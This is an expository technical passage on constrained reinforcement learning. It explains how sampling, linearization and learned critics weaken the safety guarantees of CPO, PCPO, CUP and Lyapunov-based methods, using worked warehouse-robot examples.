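# How approximation breaks the safety proofs of constrained reinforcement learning with deep networks

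## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a safety guarantee states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called a cost, which the agent incurs whenever something undesirable happens. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost under a set limit. Researchers have applied it to simulated and physical robots, and have used it to train language models to be helpful without being harmful.

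Several constrained reinforcement learning methods have safety theorems that apply to exact costs and exactly solved optimization problems. Training deep neural networks uses estimated costs and only partly solves these problems, but papers often still call the result "safe".

### Policies, values and critics

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of the agent's situation. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards,

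J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the return that the policy can expect from state s onward. The action-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage: how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

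Suppose a warehouse robot carries a parcel to a door and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a forbidden zone where people walk. At a fork, it can take a shortcut with four steps in the zone and receive a reward of 10 for a quick delivery, or take a detour that avoids the zone and receive 8. The policy picks the shortcut one time in four. Without discounting, the value at the fork is 8.5, so the shortcut has an advantage of 1.5 and the detour has an advantage of −0.5. Costs have value functions too. The expected cost at the fork is 1, so the shortcut has a cost advantage of 3 and the detour has a cost advantage of −1.

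These numbers are easy to calculate for a robot with one fork, but for a real robot a neural network, called a critic, has to estimate them from experience. The critic approximates the value function, which is the true expectation. Its estimates are good in some states but may be poor in those the robot has seldom visited.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a limit for each. In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the cost return of a policy is its expected discounted cost,

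J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

and a policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. The problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest return.

Suppose the warehouse robot's expected cost must not exceed 1. Always taking the shortcut has a cost of 4, so it is infeasible. Always taking the detour has zero cost and a return of 8. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected cost is 4p, so the best feasible choice is p = 1/4, with an expected return of 8.5. The optimal policy therefore has to choose at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions.

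Discounting gives late violations little weight in the cost return. With γ = 0.99, a step in the forbidden zone at time 300 adds only about 0.05. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that the implementations they tested train their value functions on discounted totals, while the evaluation counts every violation in full. The cost used in training is therefore a different quantity from the cost reported in the results table, even before any estimation error.

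### Exact solutions and where they stop

When the states are few and the transition probabilities known, a computer can solve a CMDP exactly by finding the occupancies μ(s, a) of the best policy. Each occupancy is the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The return is the sum of μ(s, a)·r(s, a) over all pairs, and the cost return is the sum of μ(s, a)·c(s, a), so both are linear in μ. Each state adds a linear equation requiring its expected discounted visits to equal the probability of starting there plus the expected discounted arrivals. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that this is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total occupancy of s then gives the probability that the policy takes a in s. At the warehouse fork,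 the solver would return occupancies of 1/4 and 3/4.

*Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the linear program to countably many states and gives ways to approximate it with finite programs. The practical obstacle is size. The version of the program that solves for values has one constraint for each state-action pair, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) describes as intractable once the number of states grows exponentially. The simulated humanoid in Achiam and colleagues' experiments has a state of 102 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just two levels would give about 5 × 10³⁰ states.

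So researchers search among policies that a neural network can represent, and since they seldom know the transition probabilities either, they learn from sampled episodes. These are two separate departures from the exact problem. A small warehouse with unknown dynamics needs sampling but no network, and a huge one with known dynamics needs approximation even if nobody has to sample. Deep reinforcement learning usually needs both, and its constrained methods make some or all of the following substitutions:

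- An average over a finite batch of episodes replaces the expected cost (sampled costs).
- A straight-line approximation around the current policy replaces the true cost as a function of the network's parameters (linearized constraints).
- A trained network replaces the value function or the probability of failure (learned critics).
- A charge subtracted from the reward replaces the constraint itself (penalties).
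- A few gradient steps replace the optimum that the proof refers to (unfinished optimization).

### The quantity a guarantee bounds

A safety guarantee has four parts: the quantity it bounds, the period over which the bound holds, the confidence, and the assumptions. The quantity deserves the most care, because three quite different constraints all pass under the name of safety. The optimal warehouse policy, which takes the shortcut one time in four, satisfies only the expected-cost constraint:

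| Constraint | Requirement on the robot | Shortcut one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Average steps in the zone per trip at most 1 | 1, satisfied |
| Probabilistic | Chance of entering the zone during a trip at most 5% | 25%, violated |
| Statewise | No step in the zone, ever | violated |

According to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a constraint on the expected cost return is one of the most popular formulations. It is popular because a cost return has the same structure as a reward return, so the same algorithms can estimate both. The constraint does not limit how the cost is spread over episodes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a controller that must keep a process below a maximum temperature. A CMDP limits the average cost over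 many episodes, so it does not rule out an individual excursion above that maximum. As *SteinGate* (2026) also observes, a policy can satisfy the constraint despite rare catastrophes if enough of its other episodes are safe.

Tetteh and Fleming imagine 100 episodes, of which 90 have zero cost and 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean cost is 10, which is under a limit of 25, even though one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. The mean would still be 10 in a worse case, where 99 episodes have zero cost and the robot spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining episode in the forbidden zone.

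Trained policies show this pattern. Tetteh and Fleming tested the final policies of five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, running 100 episodes per training run with a cost limit of 25. On a task in which a robot drives to goals among hazards, Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. CPO also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9. Three of the other algorithms had returns of about 25, but their mean costs were 47 to 52, well over the limit. On a pushing task, an algorithm that adjusts a penalty on cost as it trains had a mean cost of 8, and its worst tenth of episodes averaged 76. These figures are rough because each rests on three training runs and about ten bad episodes per run, but the gap between mean and tail is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

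A cumulative constraint can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting a violation in every trajectory, as Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) note in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that clips the corner of the zone for one step on each trip has a cost of 1 and meets its limit exactly. They prefer to bound the probability of any violation, and call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the whole trajectory stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ.

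A limit on expected cost can provide such a guarantee, but it is stricter than necessary. The probability of at least one step in the zone is never larger than the expected number of steps in it, so holding the expected number to δ is enough. For δ = 0.05, that means an average of at most 0.05 steps per episode, while the limit of 25 in the navigation tasks is 500 times as large. A robot that enters the zone in one episode out of a hundred and then stays for 100 steps fails with probability 0.01, which is acceptable, but its expected number of steps is 1, twenty times the limit. The term "probabilistic constraint" can also mean a bound on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds its limit, as *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) notes. Under that definition, the robot may enter the zone in every episode as long as it leaves soon enough.

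Statewise constraints apply at each moment. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the condition as h(x_t) ≤ 0 for every time t, where h is negative or zero inside the safe region. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) also starts from full compliance at each time step, but then aims to achieve it in expectation. A robot with a 2% chance of being in an unsafe zone at any given step has an expected cost of 0.02 per step, and can expect to spend 20 of every 1,000 steps there.

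The constraints coincide only when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative in these settings, so an average cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. Designers could choose that limit, but Gu and colleagues warn that such a tight bound can ruin the reward.

### Period, confidence and assumptions

A guarantee for every update covers all the policies a robot tries while it learns, whereas a guarantee at convergence covers only the final one. The difference matters a great deal for a physical robot, which can be damaged during training, but hardly at all for a simulated one. Achiam and colleagues use this difference to argue for CPO. They say that methods that learn a Lagrange multiplier alongside the policy guarantee feasibility only at convergence, whereas their theorem bounds the violation after each update. Wachi and colleagues sort some fifty algorithms by whether safety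 holds during training, after convergence or both. They credit CPO with neither, although its theorem covers every update. The theorem assumes an idealized update, which the running algorithm only approximates.

A guarantee needs a confidence level whenever the method estimates something from data, because any finite batch of episodes can be unrepresentative. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that contains all four parts of a guarantee. It analyses an algorithm that follows the reward gradient as closely as a safety condition on each step allows. If the initial policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ the constraint violation is at most a constant at all K updates, where δ̄ is the chance of an unrepresentative batch at a single update. The constant contains the bias of the cost estimates, a sampling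 tolerance ε, and a term that grows with the error in the gradient. Collecting more episodes reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

The confidence runs down with the length of training. At δ̄ = 0.001 the theorem gives nothing after 1,000 updates, since 1 − Kδ̄ has fallen to zero. To keep 95% over those updates, δ̄ must be 0.00005. The theorem also requires enough episodes per update, at least

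N ≥ 2nB² ln(4n/δ̄)/ε²,

where n is the number of policy parameters and B bounds each component of the gradient estimate. For a modest network with n = 10,000, and with B = 1 and ε = 0.1 for illustration, that comes to about 41 million episodes for each update. Nobody trains like this.

The remaining assumptions include a smooth cost function, small enough steps and a safety condition that some step can always satisfy. Mestres and colleagues list these assumptions and acknowledge that their experiments do not meet them all. They run too few episodes, use step sizes that violate the stated condition, and rely on learned critics and repeated gradient steps, which add bias that they cannot bound tightly.

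### A failed premise and a bad policy

A theorem has the form "if these conditions hold, then the cost stays within this bound". If a condition fails, the theorem no longer applies, and the cost may or may not stay within the bound. Mestres and colleagues' robots did better than the loose bound. In simulation, their method trained a humanoid to squat and crawl within its height limits, while the same training without a constraint violated those limits. The policies then worked on a physical humanoid and a small drone. The version of CPO tested in its original paper replaces the proven update with sampled, linearized estimates, yet Achiam and colleagues found that it approximately enforced the constraint in every simulated task and held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest.

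Even an exact solution to a CMDP can allow dangerous behavior. The warehouse policy solves its CMDP exactly, without any estimates, yet it takes the shortcut and sends the robot among people on one trip in four, on average.

Once a premise of the proof has failed, the case for a method depends on measurements, which support much narrower claims than a theorem does. Achiam and colleagues averaged five or ten training runs per task, and Mestres and colleagues averaged five. This is decent evidence about average costs on those tasks, but very little evidence about a collision that happens once in ten thousand episodes.

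## Constrained policy optimization: the proof compared with the algorithm that runs

CPO improves a policy in rounds. In each round, the agent runs its current policy π_k for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm uses the batch to pick the next policy, π_{k+1}. The algorithm has to estimate the cost of π_{k+1} before the agent has run it. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on that cost and derive from it an update that keeps every policy feasible. This update is too slow to use, so they replace it with a faster one that has a weaker guarantee, and then approximate that update from samples.

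### The cost of an untried policy

The proof starts from an identity that holds for any old policy π and new policy π′:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′.

Here A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy, and d^π′ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. The identity is exact, but the agent has no data from d^π′. CPO draws the states from d^π instead, which gives a surrogate for the new policy's cost:

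L(π′) = J_C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s drawn from d^π and a from π′.

The surrogate doesn't account for how changes in behavior compound. Suppose the warehouse robot turns into a side aisle on one trip in ten, and once there it cuts through the forbidden zone one time in ten, spending 100 steps in it. Its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. A new policy doubles both probabilities, so its true cost is 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4. The surrogate starts from the old cost of 1 and adds 1 for the extra turns into the aisle and 1 for the extra cuts through the zone, each calculated as if the other probability had stayed the same, for a total of 3. With a limit of 3, the new policy would pass the surrogate's check even though its true cost is over the limit.

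Achiam and colleagues bound this error in two steps. Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy at any state, in absolute value. Swapping one state distribution for the other then changes the answer by at most ε/(1−γ) times the total difference between the distributions. That total difference is in turn at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average of D_TV, the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that the new policy has moved from some actions to others in a state. Together these give

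J_C(π′) ≤ L(π′) + (2γε/(1−γ)²) · E[D_TV(s)], with s drawn from d^π.

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from adding up costs over time. The other appears because a changed action can lead the agent into unfamiliar states and keep it there.

The theorem holds for any two policies, including neural networks. Its proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, and exact advantages. The term ε is awkward because it is a maximum over every state, including those the agent has never seen.

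### The update that keeps every policy feasible

Algorithms usually control a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected value of ln(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) when the new policy chooses the actions. Two standard inequalities show that the average D_TV is at most √(D/2), where D is the average KL divergence over the old policy's states. Substituting this into the bound gives a constraint that the algorithm could check before it changes the policy:

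L(π′) + β√D ≤ d, where β = √2·γε/(1−γ)².

Any policy that meets this constraint has a true cost return of at most d. If the old policy is feasible, it meets the constraint, because D = 0 and L = J_C(π) for that policy. So if the first policy is feasible, the update always has a solution, and every later policy is feasible too. Achiam and colleagues also subtract a similar divergence penalty from the reward objective, which ensures that the reward return never falls.

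The guarantee is strong for an expected-cost constraint, but it allows only very small policy updates. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, β is about 14,000. A policy whose cost is 1 below the limit could then change only until D reached about 5 × 10⁻⁹, even in a direction that left the surrogate cost unchanged. Trust-region methods commonly allow 0.01, about two million times as much. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the step, the safe step is about 1,400 times shorter than the usual one.

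A designer would also have to know β. Achiam and colleagues call for "appropriate coefficients" but do not calculate any. If each step costs at most 1, no cost advantage can exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100, so a designer who knew only this bound would have to set β at 1.4 million. Achiam and colleagues note that the penalties are steep when γ is close to 1, and they then present an update that takes larger steps.

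### Proposition 2 and the size of its slack

CPO drops the penalties and limits the divergence directly. It looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward such that

L(π′) ≤ d and D ≤ δ.

The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogate to be a reasonable approximation. Proposition 2 says how much the change costs. If π_{k+1} solves this problem exactly, then

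J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)².

The new policy may now exceed the limit by at most the last term, the slack. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the slack is about 1,400ε. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted cost of 100, so once ε exceeds about 0.07, the bound is vacuous because every policy satisfies it.

An average KL divergence of 0.01 allows a policy to move up to about 7% of its probability from one action to another in a typical state. If the second action leads to one more unit of future cost than the first, ε is 0.07. The bound can therefore become vacuous after an ordinary full-length update, even in a task where actions make only a modest difference to safety.

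The settings in Achiam and colleagues' supplement make the bound looser still. They used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in every experiment, which gives a slack of about 5,600ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so the bound is vacuous once ε exceeds about 0.036. In their simplest task, a point-shaped robot collects apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. There are eight bombs, so the cost cannot exceed 8, and Proposition 2 is vacuous once ε exceeds about 0.0014.

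Shrinking the trust region reduces the slack only slowly. Limiting the slack to 1 at ε = 1 and γ = 0.99 requires a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which means taking the tiny steps that CPO was designed to avoid. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO to a constraint on the mean and variance of costs, says that its bound also loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks to match. At a fixed ε, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 requires dividing δ by about 10,000 to keep the same slack.

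These numbers show that Proposition 2 cannot be the reason for trusting CPO at these settings, even if a computer could solve each update exactly. They do not show that CPO's policies typically exceed the limit by hundreds. In the aisle example, the surrogate was wrong by 1. The theorem has to cover every possible environment, so its bound allows for one where a single changed action traps the agent in a costly region, even if the present environment is not like that. ε itself also shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one, which tightens the bound somewhat.

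Proposition 2 is also weaker than the earlier guarantee because its bound holds only for updates that have a solution, and the proof does not ensure that every update has one. The penalized update leaves every policy feasible, so the next update always has a solution. The trust-region update may leave the policy over the limit by some of the slack. There may then be no policy within the trust region that satisfies L(π′) ≤ d, in which case Proposition 2 does not apply to the next update.

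### Linear costs and a quadratic trust region

Even the trust-region problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO therefore approximates it around the current parameters θ_k. Writing x for the change in the parameters, it solves

maximize g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where g is the gradient of the surrogate reward, b is the gradient of the surrogate cost, c = J_C(π_k) − d is the current violation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The surrogate cost has become a straight line and the trust region an ellipsoid. The problem is now convex, and with a single constraint it has a solution in closed form.

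The original warehouse fork shows the size of the resulting error. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with probability p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)), so that its cost is 4p, and the fork is the only state. At p = 1/4, a full step with δ = 0.01 raises θ by 0.33. The straight line predicts that the cost will rise from 1 to 1.245, but it actually rises to 1.264. The KL divergence is 0.011 instead of 0.010. If the cost limit were 1.245, this step would satisfy both approximate constraints but slightly violate both real ones.

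Proposition 2 no longer covers the result, because it assumes a solution to the trust-region problem and x solves a different problem. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) object in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* that no theory bounds the difference between the two problems, and Gu and colleagues make the same objection in their review. Straight-line approximations are accurate for small steps, which is the usual defense, and in the fork example the error was only 8% of the predicted change. But this defense leaves open how small a step has to be for a network with thousands of parameters.

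Solving the approximate problem requires H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. The policy network for Achiam and colleagues' simulated humanoid has about 9,000 parameters, so H has about 81 million entries. CPO avoids inverting H by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors. The method improves an approximate answer step by step, and CPO stops it early. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which proposes a simpler alternative to CPO, counts this approximation as a third source of error, after sampling and the Taylor approximations.

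### Costs estimated from a batch

Every quantity so far has been a true expectation, but the algorithm that runs uses only the estimates ĝ, b̂, Ĥ and ĉ, all computed from one batch of episodes. Of these, ĉ is the most important for safety because it determines whether the algorithm treats the policy as feasible.

Suppose a policy has a true expected cost of 28, the limit is 25, and CPO estimates the cost by averaging 30 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 20. The estimate has a standard error of 20/√30 ≈ 3.7, so the true cost is only about 0.8 standard errors above the limit, and the estimate falls below 25 about one time in five. When this happens, CPO treats an infeasible policy as feasible and updates it to increase reward. Achiam and colleagues trained their humanoid on batches of 50,000 steps with episodes of 1,000 steps, or about 50 episodes per batch. With the same costs,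 that would reduce the chance of a mistake to about one in seven.

Rare disasters are harder to detect. If 2.8% of episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the mean is again 28, but a batch of 30 episodes has a 43% chance of containing no disaster. The estimated cost and the spread of the data are then both zero, so neither indicates a problem.

Searching makes these errors worse, because an optimizer tends to select candidates whose costs happen to be underestimated. Suppose it considers ten policies, each with a true cost of 28 and an independent cost estimate. If each has about a one in five chance of passing the constraint check, the chance that at least one passes is about nine in ten. This calculation exaggerates the effect for CPO, whose candidates share a batch and so have correlated errors. But CPO still selects for low estimates, less visibly, when it chooses the update direction.

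To see how, write the estimated cost gradient as b̂ = b + e, where e is the sampling error. When the cost constraint is active, the solution has the form

x = H⁻¹(ĝ − λb̂)/η,

where λ is the price on cost and η is the price on divergence. The batch predicts a change in cost of b̂·x, but the true change, to first order, is b·x = b̂·x − e·x. If e averages zero and is unrelated to the error in ĝ, then holding the prices fixed, the true change exceeds the prediction on average by (λ/η)·E[eᵀH⁻¹e]. This quantity is never negative. In other words, unbiased estimates of the gradient still lead to biased predictions about the chosen step, because the step leans toward whatever the batch has made to look cheap. A network with thousands of parameters offers many directions in which that can happen.

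The estimates may be biased. CPO calculates cost advantages by mixing observed costs with a critic's predictions, in proportions that the designer sets. Achiam and colleagues found that using only observed costs worked for the point robot, but for more complex robots it greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. They searched over three settings to find a better one. Overestimating the gradient is dangerous when a policy is over its limit, presumably because a small correction then looks sufficient. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) identify critics' underestimation of cost values as a key cause of violations during training.

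CPO's Proposition 2 contains no term for any of these approximations. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* acknowledges that its bounds, like CPO's, leave out the error from estimating advantages and cost returns.

### The line search and the recovery step

CPO runs a backtracking line search on the proposed step, trying the full step first and shortening it until the result passes a set of checks. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says, these are checks on the local approximations of reward and cost. The algorithm puts the new parameters into the network and recalculates the approximations on the batch it already has, without running the new policy.

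At the warehouse fork, the line search would compute a KL divergence of 0.011 and a surrogate cost of 1.264, reject the step, and accept one that was 20% shorter. It can therefore correct linearization errors and a poor conjugate gradient solution, but it cannot detect the error from compounding changes, which the surrogate ignores because its states still come from the old policy. Nor can it detect sampling error, because it reuses the batch that produced the step. There is no independent evidence about π_{k+1} until the agent runs it, and by then any damage may have happened.

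The version of CPO in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, tries up to 20 step lengths, each 0.8 times the one before, and keeps the old policy if none passes the checks. Every accepted step must keep the average KL divergence on the batch within δ. If the old policy appears feasible, the step must also improve the reward surrogate and raise the surrogate cost by no more than the room left under the limit. If the old policy is already over the limit, the step only has to avoid raising the surrogate cost, so an accepted policy may still be infeasible.

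The OmniSafe code also departs from the theorem by comparing quantities in different units, a problem unrelated to statistics. The room under the limit is in cost per episode, but the surrogate change is an average per step, and the code does not multiply it by the 1/(1−γ) that appears in L(π′). Suppose γ = 0.99 and the average episode costs 5 less than the limit. The check then allows the per-step average to rise by 5, a predicted increase of 500 in the discounted cost, which is five times the largest cost possible at 1 per step. When the code calculates the step, the same mismatch makes the constraint active only in a band about a hundred times narrower than it should be. This version tends to behave like an unconstrained algorithm below the limit and simply to reduce cost above it, which is sensible in both cases but is not the update in Proposition 2.

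When the estimated cost is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region could bring it back, the linearized problem has no solution. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the estimated cost the most:

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b.

Achiam and colleagues call this recovery step principled because CPO's ordinary solution approaches the same direction as the overlap between the trust region and the feasible set shrinks to nothing. They don't prove a bound on how long recovery takes. At the warehouse fork, a robot that takes the shortcut half the time has a cost of 2. With a cost limit of 1, δ = 0.01 and perfect gradients, recovery takes four updates. Before each update, the robot has to collect a fresh batch of data with a policy that exceeds the limit.

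### Cost shaping as a margin for error

Achiam and colleagues recognize that approximations cause violations, and their reply is to build in a factor of safety. Instead of constraining the cost C, they constrain a larger cost

C⁺ = C + Δ, with Δ ≥ 0.

In the paper's experiments, Δ is the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, as predicted by a small neural network. The network learns from the agent's experience and changes in every round. The prediction also gives the agent an earlier signal, because the cost rises before the agent reaches danger.

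Suppose that the shortcut in the warehouse takes the robot through the zone for four steps, and that the risk network predicts five steps ahead with perfect accuracy. The robot incurs an extra cost of p at each of the five steps before it could enter the zone. If it takes the shortcut, it incurs an extra 1 at each of the first three steps in the zone, since the next step is also unsafe. With the true cost of 4p, the shaped cost is 4p + 5p + 3p = 12p. A limit of 1 on C⁺ therefore keeps p to at most 1/12 and the true cost to at most 1/3. This leaves a margin of two thirds of the limit, but the robot has to give up most of its shortcuts.

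Because Δ is never negative, the shaped cost return is never lower than the true one, however bad the risk network is. So a policy whose exact shaped cost is within the limit is feasible for the original problem. But the size of the margin depends on the network's predictions. If the network predicts half the true risk, the shaped cost falls to 8p and the robot can take the shortcut one time in eight. If it predicts no risk, there is no margin. The margin matters most when a new policy reaches unfamiliar states, where the network has the least data.

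Shaping thus adds another estimate to deal with errors in the earlier ones. The algorithm still has to estimate the shaped cost return from a batch and linearize its gradient. No theorem connects Δ to the size of those errors, so nobody can choose it to give, say, 95% confidence. Because the network changes between rounds, an unchanged policy may meet the shaped limit in one round and fail it in the next. Achiam and colleagues set the weight on Δ to 1 in most tasks and to 0.01 in one, and did not use shaping in the bomb task because its episodes were short. They found that shaping generally improved adherence to the true limit, and it seems sensible as an engineering margin.

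### What "near-constraint satisfaction" promises

"Constrained Policy Optimization" claims "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in its abstract. For the exact trust-region update, the guarantee is that the expected cost return exceeds the limit by at most the slack in Proposition 2, if the update has a solution. At the paper's own settings, this slack can be so large that every possible policy falls within it.

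Constrained policy optimization has a weaker guarantee in practice than in the proof. When the current policy appears feasible and the line search works as the paper describes, the accepted step satisfies a surrogate constraint on one batch of data collected before the update. This test is useful, but a step can pass it even when the next policy's true cost return exceeds the limit by any amount.

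The CPO paper acknowledges its approximations, but it also says that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", without the "near", and presents it as suitable for neural networks. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues, 2024), which uses CPO to help detect faults in industrial systems, likewise credits it with theoretical guarantees throughout training. A few sentences later, it notes that CPO's approximations can produce infeasible policies. Both statements have a basis in the CPO paper, but the guarantees apply to the exact update, while the infeasible policies come from the program that approximates it.

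### PCPO and CUP: projecting back to the limit

Later methods keep the surrogate but change how they solve for the next policy. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which splits the update into two steps. PCPO first takes the best trust-region step for reward, ignoring the cost. If the resulting policy violates the linearized cost constraint, PCPO moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. Such a point exists even when the current policy is well over the limit, so PCPO needs no separate recovery step. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a more recent method, describes PCPO's drawback as enforcing feasibility only after the reward step.

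PCPO has the same upper bound on cost as CPO when it starts from a feasible policy. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues also prove a bound for infeasible starting policies, which CPO does not have. This bound replaces δ with δ + α(J_C(π_k) − d)², so it loosens as the current violation grows. The factor α is smaller when a small change in the policy has a large effect on its cost. Both proofs assume that the set of policies satisfying the constraint is convex and treat KL divergence as symmetric, which is only approximately true for nearby policies. The proof for infeasible policies also uses a quadratic approximation. These steps are reasonable for a small update, but they mean that the theorem, as well as the algorithm, relies on approximation.

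PCPO's experiments used a much smaller trust region, with δ = 10⁻⁴. For the robot tasks, with γ = 0.995, the slack is about 560ε, a tenth of CPO's. For two traffic-control tasks, γ was 0.999, and this longer horizon outweighs the smaller trust region, raising the slack to about 14,000ε. The largest possible cost in those tasks is 1,000, at 1 per step.

PCPO also drops the line search. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues present this as a simplification, and it saves computation, but it removes the only check on whether the real network satisfies the surrogate constraint. The paper's main text also omits the factor of 1/(1−γ) from the cost constraint, although the proof includes it and *CSPO* restores it. At γ = 0.995, a program that followed the main text literally would give changes in cost 1/200 of their proper weight. The theorem applies only to the version that measures the projection by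 KL divergence. In the experiments, the version that used ordinary distance between parameters satisfied the constraint better, and Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that a poor estimate of H can distort the KL version's update direction.

CUP, the algorithm from Yang, Ji and colleagues, has the same two stages but does not use the linear and quadratic approximations. It improves and projects the policy by ordinary gradient steps on the surrogates themselves, so it needs neither H nor the conjugate gradient method. It also restores the √D penalty that CPO dropped, and extends the theory to the mixed estimates of advantage that practical algorithms use. But for any mixture that gives weight to later observed costs, the bound contains the number of states. That number is infinite for a robot whose state is a list of real numbers, which makes the slack infinite too.

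In CUP's theorem, the slack is also proportional to β, the weight on the penalty inside CUP's cost constraint, and the paper concludes that safety becomes exact as β goes to zero. This seems to conflict with the side-aisle example, because a constraint with β = 0 is the plain surrogate, which estimated the new policy's cost as 3 when its true cost was 4.

The implementation of CUP replaces the expectations with batch averages. It carries out the projection by alternating gradient steps on the policy with updates to a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the estimated cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. This removes the Taylor and matrix errors, but it replaces a closed-form solution with an optimization that may stop before it converges, in which case the projected policy may violate even the estimated constraint.

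## Lyapunov-based methods: from exact constraints at every state to learned averages

CPO estimates a new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visits, so it can miss dangers in states that only the new policy reaches. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) instead check the new policy in every state. With finitely many states and exact costs, their method keeps every policy feasible, with no slack and no limit on how far one update may move the policy. Their deep-network versions use learned estimates in this check. A later version for robots averages the check over sampled states, which turns it into CPO's constraint.

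### A cost budget for every state

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity, much like energy, that never rises while a system runs. Engineers use such functions to prove that a system settles down. Chow and colleagues use one as a budget for future costs. Their function L gives each state s an amount L(s) of zero or more, and it is zero once the episode has ended. A policy π stays within the budget if, in every state,

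E[c(s, a) + L(s′)] ≤ L(s), with a from π,

where s′ is the next state. The cost now plus the budget in the next state must, on average, be no more than the budget in the present state. The left-hand side is a Bellman operator applied to L, which means that it adds one step of cost to the expected value of L a step later. The budget in the starting state s₀ must also be within the cost limit, so L(s₀) ≤ d.

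These conditions are enough to make the policy feasible. At the start, the first condition gives L(s₀) ≥ E[c₀ + L(s₁)]. The condition also holds in s₁, whichever state that turns out to be, so L(s₁) is at least the expected value of c₁ + L(s₂). Substituting this gives L(s₀) ≥ E[c₀ + c₁ + L(s₂)]. Applying the operator again and again until the episode ends, where L is zero, leaves

d ≥ L(s₀) ≥ E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] = J_C(π).

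Chow and colleagues assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, so they don't discount costs. With discounting, the same argument works if γ multiplies L(s′).

The argument does not depend on comparing the new policy with an old one, so it needs no trust region. But the condition must hold in every state the agent can reach, because a failure in even one breaks the chain of inequalities there.

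### Spending the spare budget

To find a suitable L, the method starts from a feasible baseline policy π_B. The baseline's expected future cost satisfies all the conditions, but using it as L rules out improvements that incur more cost than the baseline. If the warehouse robot's baseline always takes the detour, its expected future cost at the fork is zero, so L would forbid the shortcut even though the limit is 1.

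Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance ε̃(s) to the cost of each visit to a state (it is unrelated to the ε in CPO's bounds). L(s) is then the total cost plus allowances that the baseline expects from s onward. Let Q_L(s, a) be the same total when the agent first takes action a. The condition in each state becomes

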